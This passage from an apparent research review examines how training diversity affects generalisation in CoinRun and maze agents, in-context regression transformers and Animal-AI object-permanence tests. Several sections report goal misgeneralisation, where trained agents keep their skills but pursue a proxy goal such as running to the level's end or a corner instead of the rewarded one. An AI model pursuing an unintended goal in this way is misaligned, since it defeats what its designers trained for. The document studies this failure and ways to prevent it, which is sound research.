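Two further studies concern how language models arrive at such beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism for updating a character's beliefs when that character can observe another. The model uses an internal label to fetch information about the observed character and adds it to what the observer believes. This is close to what Standoff requires, although the language model gets its facts about visibility from text. Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a student thesis poster, found that the same attention heads mattered whether a story concerned a person's outdated belief or an outdated photograph. Because a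 photograph has no point of view, the model may be using a general way of comparing an old record with the present state. That would be enough for Standoff too, where the opponent's belief is by design only such a record.

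## How many game levels an agent needs: CoinRun and the maze agent

Standoff's variety was limited to 296 orderings of events. Games with procedurally generated levels don't have this limit. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines every random choice about platforms, pits and enemies. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed almost always gives a new one. Researchers can therefore train one agent on 100 levels and another on 16,000, keep everything else equal, and test both on levels that neither has played. This lets them measure training diversity exactly, but only for the factors that the program varies, since everything else is the same in every level.

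### Closing the gap in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun for experiments of this kind. The agent is a network that receives a small picture of the scene at each time step and picks a move. It starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin brings a reward. Reinforcement learning trains the network by making it more likely to pick moves that tend to lead to reward.

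The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every episode. Each trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had, and then played unseen levels from the same generator. The researchers ran everything five times and tried two network designs. The better design solved these percentages of levels:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | Unseen levels solved |
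|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new one each episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. The gap between success rates on training levels and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels and nearly disappeared at 16,000. Lack of practice does not explain the 100-level agent's failures. The ninth agent played about 2 million levels, one per episode, so its episodes lasted about 130 steps on average. At that rate, the 100-level agent played each of its levels about 20,000 times.

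The number of levels an agent needs depends on the network and the game. The better design, trained on 2,000 levels, did slightly better on new levels than the simpler design trained on an unlimited number (90.9% against 90.0%). In a maze game where the agent saw only the patch around it, the gap between performance on training levels and new ones was still almost 12 points at 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the experiment to a suite of games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

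All of these tests use randomly held-out levels, so an agent that solves 98% of new levels may still depend on something that every level shares.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a CoinRun agent to find out what it had learned to detect. They had trained it for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only one level in 200. Besides choosing moves, the network outputs a value, which estimates its chance of reaching the coin, marked down slightly for delay. The researchers traced this value back to the activity of a hidden layer with a method called integrated gradients. The method scales the layer's activity up from zero to its actual strength and calculates along the way how sensitive the value is to each unit. If *a* is the activity of a unit and *F* the value as a function of the whole layer's activity,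 then

share of the unit = *a* × average of ∂*F*/∂*a* along the way.

The units' shares add up to the difference between the actual value and the value the network would give if the layer's activations were all zero. Hilton and colleagues then combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the patches of game images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value and hazards usually lowered it.

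To check that the agent used these features, they edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws killed it in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

One of the agent's rare failures occurred when a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. The network processed one frame at a time and had no memory, so it could not have learned object permanence from any number of levels.

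The features that people could interpret were concentrated in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which picks out objects. CoinRun also randomises the arrangement of objects, while their appearance varies little and the rules of the game stay the same. This match suggested what Hilton and colleagues call the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. The argument for "only if" is that a network trained on few game levels can succeed by memorising them, so training doesn't favour features that generalise to new ones. The "if" is less strict because a feature also has to matter for the task, and the researchers expected this half to hold very often but not always.

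The test of this idea used two agents for each of seven training-set sizes. Two researchers separately scored eight features of each agent without knowing how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value made sense, which ruled out features for background scenery. The table gives the average for each set size and the spread of the four scores.

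| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

The trend is strong, but the measurements are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the value rose smoothly in agents that had memorised how long each level lasted. They stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it, and they called the hypothesis "highly unproven". As the number of training levels increased to 1,000, the agents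 got better at new levels without any visible gain in interpretability.

Interpretable features at a level of abstraction where training had little variety would refute the "only if" half. Hilton and colleagues wondered whether very large networks might develop them. The "if" half would lose its force if networks often failed to develop interpretable features despite ample variety that mattered for the task. One of their experiments points that way. They retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the game's objects, to add low-level variety, but a standard method for visualising features still produced only clouds of colour. They suggested that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, since the agent could still get by on small patterns of pixels. They may well be right, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if the meaning of "diverse enough" can change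 after a failure. A stricter test would randomise one level of abstraction at a time, by an amount fixed in advance, and check whether the interpretable features move to the corresponding layer. No one seems to have retested the hypothesis directly.

### Many levels with the coin in one place

The coin feature shows why counting levels is not enough. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the network's value estimate should rise by two points there. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, with much the same result. Another million levels of this kind would not distinguish these rules from each other or from a rule that ignores the coin.

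Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin at random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In the terms used earlier, the agent had learned abstractions for running and jumping, but a shortcut for where to go.

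The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent on its way to the end runs into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference is small and could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava better, so it is not good evidence that the agent partly grasped the goal.

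"Go right" describes only the part of the network that chooses moves. Langosco and colleagues examined the value output separately. Across 950 pictures, the value was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. (Hilton and colleagues had found that coins raised the value, but they used a different network and an earlier version of the game.) When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the value was highest just before the wall. The value output had thus learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the part that chooses moves had learned to keep going right, and both rules had been good enough for 100,000 levels.

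When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, agents ran past it to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced the problem further. Not all of those 2,000 levels required different moves for "go right" and "get the coin", since a randomly placed coin may lie on the agent's path. The other 98,000 could not have taught agents which goal to pursue, because both goals call for the same moves in those levels.

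An agent can also learn to go for the coin without seeing it in every part of the level during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent entirely on levels from the more varied generator, with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. In the test, the agent went for coins placed anywhere.

### The maze agent and its corner

Training on a fifth of the range worked less well in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the corner, and varied the region from 1 to 16 squares a side. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed at random anywhere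 in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The full grid measures 25 by 25, so a region five squares wide covers a fifth of its width, the same fraction as in the successful CoinRun experiment. The results may differ because CoinRun images are centred on the agent, so a coin halfway along a level looks much like one near the end. The maze network receives an image of the whole maze, in which the corner is easy to distinguish from everywhere else.

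People have disputed what the mouse trained with the five-by-five region learned. Langosco and colleagues describe such agents as pursuing the corner even after it has become an imperfect guide to the cheese's location. But in training, a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped there would often have missed cheese a few squares away, and the trained mouse reliably found it.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied this network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside the training region. Each maze had a square where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. Using three distances, the researchers predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the split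 to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. Because the mouse has to go around walls, straight-line distance doesn't determine the length of its trip, so it was evidently not just choosing the shorter one. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation, including how close the cheese looks, determines which one it pursues.

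They also found eleven channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, that were active at the location of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the mouse towards the corresponding spot. These interventions are the kind described earlier for a "line is blocked" variable, and they show that the network detects cheese well outside the training region and uses that information.

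That is hard to explain if the mouse's only goal is the corner. But the mouse need not have two or more distinct goals, because a single rule in which cheese attracts it less at greater distances could produce the same statistics. Heat maps of 10,000 mazes, posted on a forum by Monte M, show that the mouse always found the cheese within the training region and that its success rate varied non-linearly with the cheese's distance from the corner. A student project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, found channels in the last convolutional layer that each represent a direction to move in. Following these channels led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but they often pointed to the top right when it was elsewhere. A cheese-finding mechanism that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar places seems to explain this at least as well as a second goal taking over.

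The best evidence that the mouse had separate goals for the cheese and the corner is that Mini and colleagues could influence them separately. They recorded how the layer's activity changed when cheese was added to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to head there, and doing both at once had both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner. Because each change worked in only one direction, the experiment does not establish two independent goals. It is safer to say that the mouse learned to find cheese, but in a way still tied to where cheese had been in training.

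### How rare discriminating levels can be

These experiments left open how small the share of discriminating levels can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied that share from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, using three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, but the discriminating levels put the cheese and the dish in different places. The third rewards the mouse for opening chests with keys. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key, while its discriminating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

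Discriminating levels may have no effect on training if they are rare. Scale the reward so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of discriminating levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each discriminating level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within some margin ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse is an acceptable result. For example, if one level in 100 is discriminating, the mouse's average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible, which is within a margin of 0.02. This does not show that training will produce such a mouse, only that the average reward does not rule it out.

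With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of their levels to be discriminating to learn the intended goal, both in the game where the cheese was usually in the corner and in the game with keys and chests. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training that concentrates on the agent's worst levels. The regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas this alternative aims to minimise the highest average regret on any mixture. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on the discriminating levels, so a program that selects levels with high regret will keep choosing them until the mouse's behaviour changes.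 If the mouse can see the whole level, a perfect policy has no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of perfect by this measure has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture, including one made up entirely of discriminating levels.

The practical methods only approximate this. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. A more advanced one also makes small random edits to the stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version learned the intended goal if 1% of levels were discriminating, while ordinary training failed at that share. Some versions succeeded with a smaller share. The strongest version, which combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was discriminating.

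That calculation solves each maze with a graph algorithm, but most real tasks can't be solved that way. The alternative is to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has obtained on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the editing method did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. An agent seldom does well by chance on a level with few chests, so the estimated regret there is too low and the program skips levels it should repeat. No method can replay a level that never appears, so when the training levels included no discriminating cases, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

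### Whether a few well-chosen episodes are enough

An agent can thus learn from a few well-chosen levels what it cannot learn from any number of ordinary ones, but the agents in these experiments still trained for many episodes. The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million time steps. At about 130 steps per episode, that is roughly 1.5 million episodes, 2% of which is 30,000. The regret-based methods need fewer discriminating levels to begin with because they replay and vary the ones they find. This reduces the number of distinct levels needed but not the amount of practice.

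The agent also had less to learn from the discriminating levels than from the rest. It learned to run, jump and find its way from thousands of other levels, and needed the discriminating ones only to change what it aimed for. An agent trained on 100 levels with the coin in a different place each time would presumably have a better idea of what to aim for, but would still die on many new levels before reaching the coin. A direct test would compare training on a few hundred levels with the coin in varied places against training on 100,000 with the coin at the end, and count deaths separately from missed coins. The corresponding maze test would allow the cheese on 25 squares spread over the whole grid, the same number as the corner region contains.

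Choosing the levels well takes knowledge. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they knew which shortcut they were trying to break. Regret-based training can find levels that break a shortcut without anyone specifying the shortcut, provided that it has access to those levels, the reward is still correct on them, and it can estimate how well a better agent would have done.

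## When a network stops memorising tasks: regression with a known right answer

The maze results could be disputed because nobody could specify exactly what a cheese-seeking or corner-seeking mouse would do in every maze. Linear regression avoids this problem. Each answer is a weighted sum of several input numbers plus random noise, and the network has to work out the weights from examples. Researchers can calculate the best possible predictions for a network that has memorised its training tasks and for one that has learned a general method, then check which set a trained network's predictions match.

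### Learning from a prompt

These experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. After training, the network receives a prompt with a few example pairs (x, y) from a single task, followed by a new x, and has to predict the matching y. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to the task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

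A prompt may contain only a dozen examples, but the network can use them because it has already trained on millions of other prompts. The most important number here is how many distinct tasks those prompts cover.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer on prompts that each came from a new task with 20 input numbers. Least squares, the standard method for such problems, can solve a noise-free task of this size exactly after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have reached this accuracy by recalling similar tasks, but it had trained on an unlimited supply of new tasks, so the experiments did not show whether a fixed set would be enough.

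### Two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of M tasks. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight coefficients, drawn at random from a normal distribution. Every example follows the equation

y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying each coefficient by the matching input number and adding up the results. The variance of the noise, σ², was 0.25. For each training prompt, the program picked one of the M tasks and generated 16 new pairs, and the network predicted each y from the pairs before it. The tasks recurred during training but the prompts did not.

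The predictor with the lowest possible training error stores all M vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. Its estimate of w is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The inner sum is task i's total squared error on the examples in the prompt, so a task that fits them badly gets almost no weight.

The other ideal predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero so that noise affects it less:

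ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their answers and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't use the training tasks. Ridge regression is the best predictor on average for tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution, and with enough examples its estimate approaches the true w for any task.

An invented case with M = 2 shows how the two predictors differ. Let x be a single number, so that each task is a slope, and let the training tasks have slopes 1 and −1. A prompt comes from a third task with slope 2. Without noise, its examples might be (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network must predict y for x = 3. Slope 1 misses the two answers by 1 and 2, giving a squared error of 5, and slope −1 misses them by 3 and 6, giving 45. The weights are therefore in the ratio exp(−10) to exp(−90), so the memorising predictor puts almost all the weight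 on slope 1 and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.90 and predicts 5.71.

| Source of the prompt | Right answer at x = 3 | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, in training | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| Slope 2, new | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

More examples from the third task would not help the memorising predictor, because no average of 1 and −1 can be 2. On the trained task, however, it is slightly better than ridge regression. Training therefore always slightly favours memorising as long as the number of tasks is finite.

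A new task does not always distinguish the two predictors. If the third slope were 0 and there were no noise, the memorising predictor would weight its two stored slopes equally and correctly predict 0. To avoid relying on a single prompt, Raventós and colleagues measured the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each ideal predictor, averaged over many prompts from both trained and new tasks. A network whose predictions are close to one predictor's and far from the other's has learned something that behaves like the first.

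### Where the network switches

The main network trained on 128 million prompts whatever the value of M, so fewer tasks meant more prompts for each. Raventós and colleagues tested it on tasks lying between pairs of trained tasks, and also checked what happened when they increased the number of prompts per task:

| Tasks in training | Prompts per task | Performance midway between two trained tasks | Effect of more prompts per task |
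|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 million | Like the memorising predictor | Closer to memorising |
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Better than memorising, worse than ridge | Closer to memorising |
| 32,768 | about 3,900 | Like ridge | Closer to ridge |

The switch happens gradually as the number of training tasks grows. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor. With more tasks, the network did increasingly well on new ones. Raventós and colleagues emphasise a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more prompts from the same tasks made the network more specialised below this threshold and more general above it. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the number of prompts per step gave the same threshold.

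With 32,768 training tasks, the ideal memorising predictor still did much worse than ridge on new tasks, while the network did not. The tasks therefore did not cover the space densely enough for memorising to work everywhere. Blurring each stored task to cover its surroundings improved the memorising predictor, but the network still beat it. The threshold at which the network stopped memorising rose only from about 16,000 to 65,000 tasks when the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

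The network therefore learned a rule that scored worse on its training tasks than memorising would have. A smaller transformer stopped memorising somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 training tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised this threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

### Training on part of the space

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so in principle a large enough training set would contain something close to any of them. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, so it was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew training tasks only from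 a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180°, where it covers the whole sphere. They tested each network on tasks from bands 5° wide, all the way to the opposite pole, with 50 examples per prompt.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole, which is at least 55° from the nearest task in a 120° cap. With noisy answers, the switch came at about 135°. The ideal predictor for tasks from a cap can never estimate a vector outside it, so the networks trained on wider caps had again learned something more general than the best solution to their training problem.

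The missing region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap about 99%. Random tasks would rarely fall outside these caps, so a tester has to choose tasks there deliberately, as in the example with nine of ten wall positions. Coverage does not fully explain the switch, because the switch stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The number of layers in the transformer did not affect the angle.

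Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, along with the size of the cap, using 480 networks in all. With few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside, so they would have passed an ordinary held-out test. They succeeded everywhere only with many tasks from a wide cap, though near the boundary a wider cap could partly make up for fewer tasks.

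When a prompt contained only a few examples, networks trained on narrow caps predicted tasks inside their cap better than least squares did, because they had in effect learned roughly which tasks to expect.

A network that matches the predictions of a general method may not be carrying out that method. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used 20-dimensional inputs but confined the training inputs to ten dimensions. The network did well on new prompts within those ten dimensions and badly on inputs from the other ten, which least squares handles equally well. Restricting the tasks instead of the inputs had much the same result. This is a harsher test than a cap, because even a narrow cap contains some variation in every direction, while these networks had no training signal from half of the space. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity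 on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for tasks built from low-dimensional subspaces, that diverse training can lead to generalisation in regions where training tasks have zero probability. The spread of the training tasks evidently matters, as well as their number.

The failure was also visible inside the network. For familiar prompts, the activity just before the output varied mainly along the same two directions. Hill and colleagues used this to define a normal range. Activity fell within it for 94% of held-out familiar prompts but only 19% of prompts from the untrained dimensions.

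### Simplicity against fit

Since memorising always gives a lower training error, it is puzzling that the general solution appears at all. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a contest between simplicity and fit. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two ideal predictors and calculate the balance after N training steps as

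log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (advantage in training error) − (penalty for extra complexity).

Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the simpler ridge solution is favoured. As evidence accumulates, the first term grows and memorising can overtake ridge. Adding tasks delays this because a longer list is more complex and has a smaller advantage over ridge. The changeover comes when the log-odds are zero. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of the penalty to the advantage would quadruple the training needed. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the delay grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

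After fitting only three numbers (α, γ and one in the penalty), the researchers could predict the network's outputs throughout training, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 would be a perfect fit). But they measured complexity crudely, as the size of a compressed file containing the predictor's code and data, and in three settings of a classification task they multiplied one of the sizes by five to make the theory work. The formula is therefore better evidence that a trade-off exists than of what complexity means for a transformer.

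*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measured complexity in the network itself, by how much its error rises when its weights shift slightly. By this measure too, memorising became more complex as tasks were added. It became more complex than ridge at around the number of tasks where networks began to pass through a ridge-like stage. The measure levelled off above 32 tasks, which the theory had not predicted.

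*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a more mechanistic explanation. The tasks were Markov chains, which here are random sequences of ten possible symbols where each symbol depends only on the one before it. The general solution predicts the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt. The memorising solution condenses the prompt into a code for one of the stored chains. When the researchers replaced this code with one from another chain's prompt, the network's predictions switched to that chain, so the two solutions differ inside the network as well as in behaviour.

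With fewer than about 94 chains, the memorising circuit usually formed first and held back the general one. Near that number, some networks memorised and others generalised, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the growth of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Labelling each sequence with its chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold. These results are good evidence that a race between circuits sets the threshold, at least for Markov chains.

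### Whether memorisation comes back

A network can learn the general solution and then lose it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes this in a classification task. Earlier work had stopped training after 500,000 steps, but with much longer training, stored answers gradually replaced in-context learning, even though in-context learning could solve the task. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a network can end up with a hybrid of stored answers and use of the prompt, rather than pure memorisation. This hybrid shared some circuitry with the in-context solution it replaced.

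In regression, the outcome depends on the number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues' networks moved towards ridge and then back to memorising when trained on 16 to 128 tasks. With 362 or more, they stayed with ridge until training ended. That number is far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but Carroll and colleagues' networks had only two layers and the two thresholds were defined differently, so neither number is universal.

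Researchers disagree about what would happen above the threshold if training continued. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times longer, for 2 million steps, and the threshold did not change. With smaller sets of tasks, the number of steps the network took to get closest to ridge had grown roughly in proportion to M^0.47. If that pattern had held for sets of more than 1,024 tasks, the network would have started moving away from ridge during the longer run, but it did not.

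Wurgaft and colleagues consider this conclusion refuted. In their own regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the predictions approached ridge during training but approached the memorising predictor even faster. Measuring only the distance to ridge can therefore miss a drift towards memorising. But this result doesn't show that the network will eventually abandon ridge, because a network can approach both predictors at once just by becoming more accurate. Their training runs ended before the point where the reversal was expected.

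For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, extrapolating from how long networks trained on fewer chains took to start memorising. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, the network learns the general solution and later switches to memorising. The delay before this switch grows so steeply towards 7,000 that they expect the general solution to last indefinitely above that number, because the network cannot store and retrieve that many chains.

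Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data memorising requires in a still simpler problem. Each training document is a random draw of words from one of a fixed set of topics, and each topic is a list of word probabilities. For an ideal learner, the error that memorising could still remove is roughly the number of unknown probabilities divided by twice the number of training words. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, there are about 16,000 probabilities, so memorising needs many times that number of training words. The in-context solution needs the same amount of data however many topics there are. More topics therefore lengthen the period in which the network uses the in-context solution, but a network with enough capacity, data and training must eventually specialise. The predictions matched the results from trained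 transformers without any fitted parameters. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar contrast over training time, in which test error rises when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

The topic formula does not strictly apply to regression, but a similar count is still useful for Raventós and colleagues' network. At 32,768 tasks, there were about 262,000 coefficients to learn and 2 billion training examples, or nearly 8,000 per coefficient. An ideal learner would have known the tasks almost exactly, so the network probably did not stay with ridge regression for lack of data. The remaining explanations are limited capacity, too few training steps or something about how the weights change. Carroll and colleagues considered such causes for their own networks and could not decide between them.

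### From regression to occlusion

If we compare regression with occlusion, the hidden vector w corresponds to the wall's position, which changes from scene to scene, and the linear equation corresponds to the line-of-sight rule. The networks generalised to new vectors, but every test kept the equation. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer on kinds of function absent from its training. It behaved as if it were fitting the prompt with the kinds from its training. Success in regression is therefore closer to handling a wall in a new place than to handling a passing lorry after training on fixed walls.

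The prompt also makes regression easier in one respect, because it includes examples with correct answers from the task being tested. By contrast, a network facing an unfamiliar scene usually has to apply what it has learned without seeing any answers for that scene.

The main obstacle to repeating the analysis for occlusion is that nobody can write down the predictions of an ideal network that has merely memorised its scenes. A simulator can provide the right answers by computing what is hidden, but the memorising network's predictions depend on which scenes it treats as similar. Two scenes may be alike in their pixels, the shape of the screen or the path of the ball, and no angle between them determines which similarity matters. Counting how many tasks there are is hard for the same reason, a difficulty that Raventós and colleagues raise for language. Even work on Markov chains needed four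 reference predictors instead of two, because a network could use either single symbols or pairs.

The experimental design carries over to video networks more easily than the numbers do. One could train networks on the same total number of clips, divided among 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of occlusion event, and hold out some kinds for testing. One would also have to test throughout training, because a network that fails at the end may have passed halfway through.

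## Searching for hidden rewards: game agents compared with children

A group based mainly at the University of Cambridge has programmed an agent that has no object permanence and counted how many tests of it the agent passes anyway. The tests take place in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional video game for recreating laboratory experiments on animals. Such an agent can stand in for an ideal memorising network, whose response to a hidden object nobody can calculate.

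### What the agent sees

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a square arena 40 times as wide as the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a picture from its own point of view and takes one of nine actions, which combine moving forwards or backwards with turning by six degrees. Touching a green ball earns a reward and ends the episode. Touching a red zone, often called lava, ends it with a penalty. The score also falls over time. Experimenters can hold the agent still at the start so that it has to watch before it can move.

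Suppose an agent held in this way watches a green ball roll behind a wall. The green patch in the picture shrinks at the wall's edge and disappears. After that, the picture is the same as if there had never been a ball, so the agent has to rely on what it saw earlier.

The test battery O-PIAAGETS, named after Piaget, contains more than 12,000 tasks of this sort. The studies described here used three groups of them:

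| Task | Hidden version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, from tests on primates | The ball drops behind one of three walls, and the agent must choose a ramp that it cannot climb back up | The walls are transparent or missing |
| Grid, an extension of the cup task | The ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 deep holes | The holes are too shallow to hide the ball |
| Chick, from tests on day-old chicks | The ball rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall | The ball stays in view |

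An agent that fails both versions probably has trouble with ramps, steering or lava. If it fails only the hidden version, the problem is more likely to be object permanence or memory. Varying how long the ball is hidden helps separate those two, since a short memory should hurt performance more after a long wait. Simpler tasks test whether the agent can reach a visible ball at all.

An agent could also pass many hidden tasks by going to the place where it last saw the ball and searching from there. Some of the chick tasks rule this out by blacking out the agent's view while the ball is still midway between the two sides. When the view returns, the ball is behind a wall. The agent has to infer the ball's position from its earlier path or by elimination, for instance because only one wall is tall enough to hide it.

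A different shortcut, going behind the largest wall, works in many chick tasks. It fails in the cup tasks, where the three walls are equally wide, and in the grid tasks, which have no walls. An agent that relies on either shortcut alone will therefore fail some tasks if it is tested on all three groups. An agent that went to the ball's last visible position, but switched to the largest wall after a blackout, might still pass most of the tasks. The blackout tasks also require more than permanence, because an agent might represent the ball as still existing but be unable to work out which way it went.

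### How PPO and Dreamer-v3 did

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two reinforcement learning methods in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. PPO directly adjusts how the agent chooses actions. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the agent's surroundings, which predicts future states and rewards from past ones. This model ought to help the agent find a ball hidden behind a wall, because a good prediction of what is there has to include the ball.

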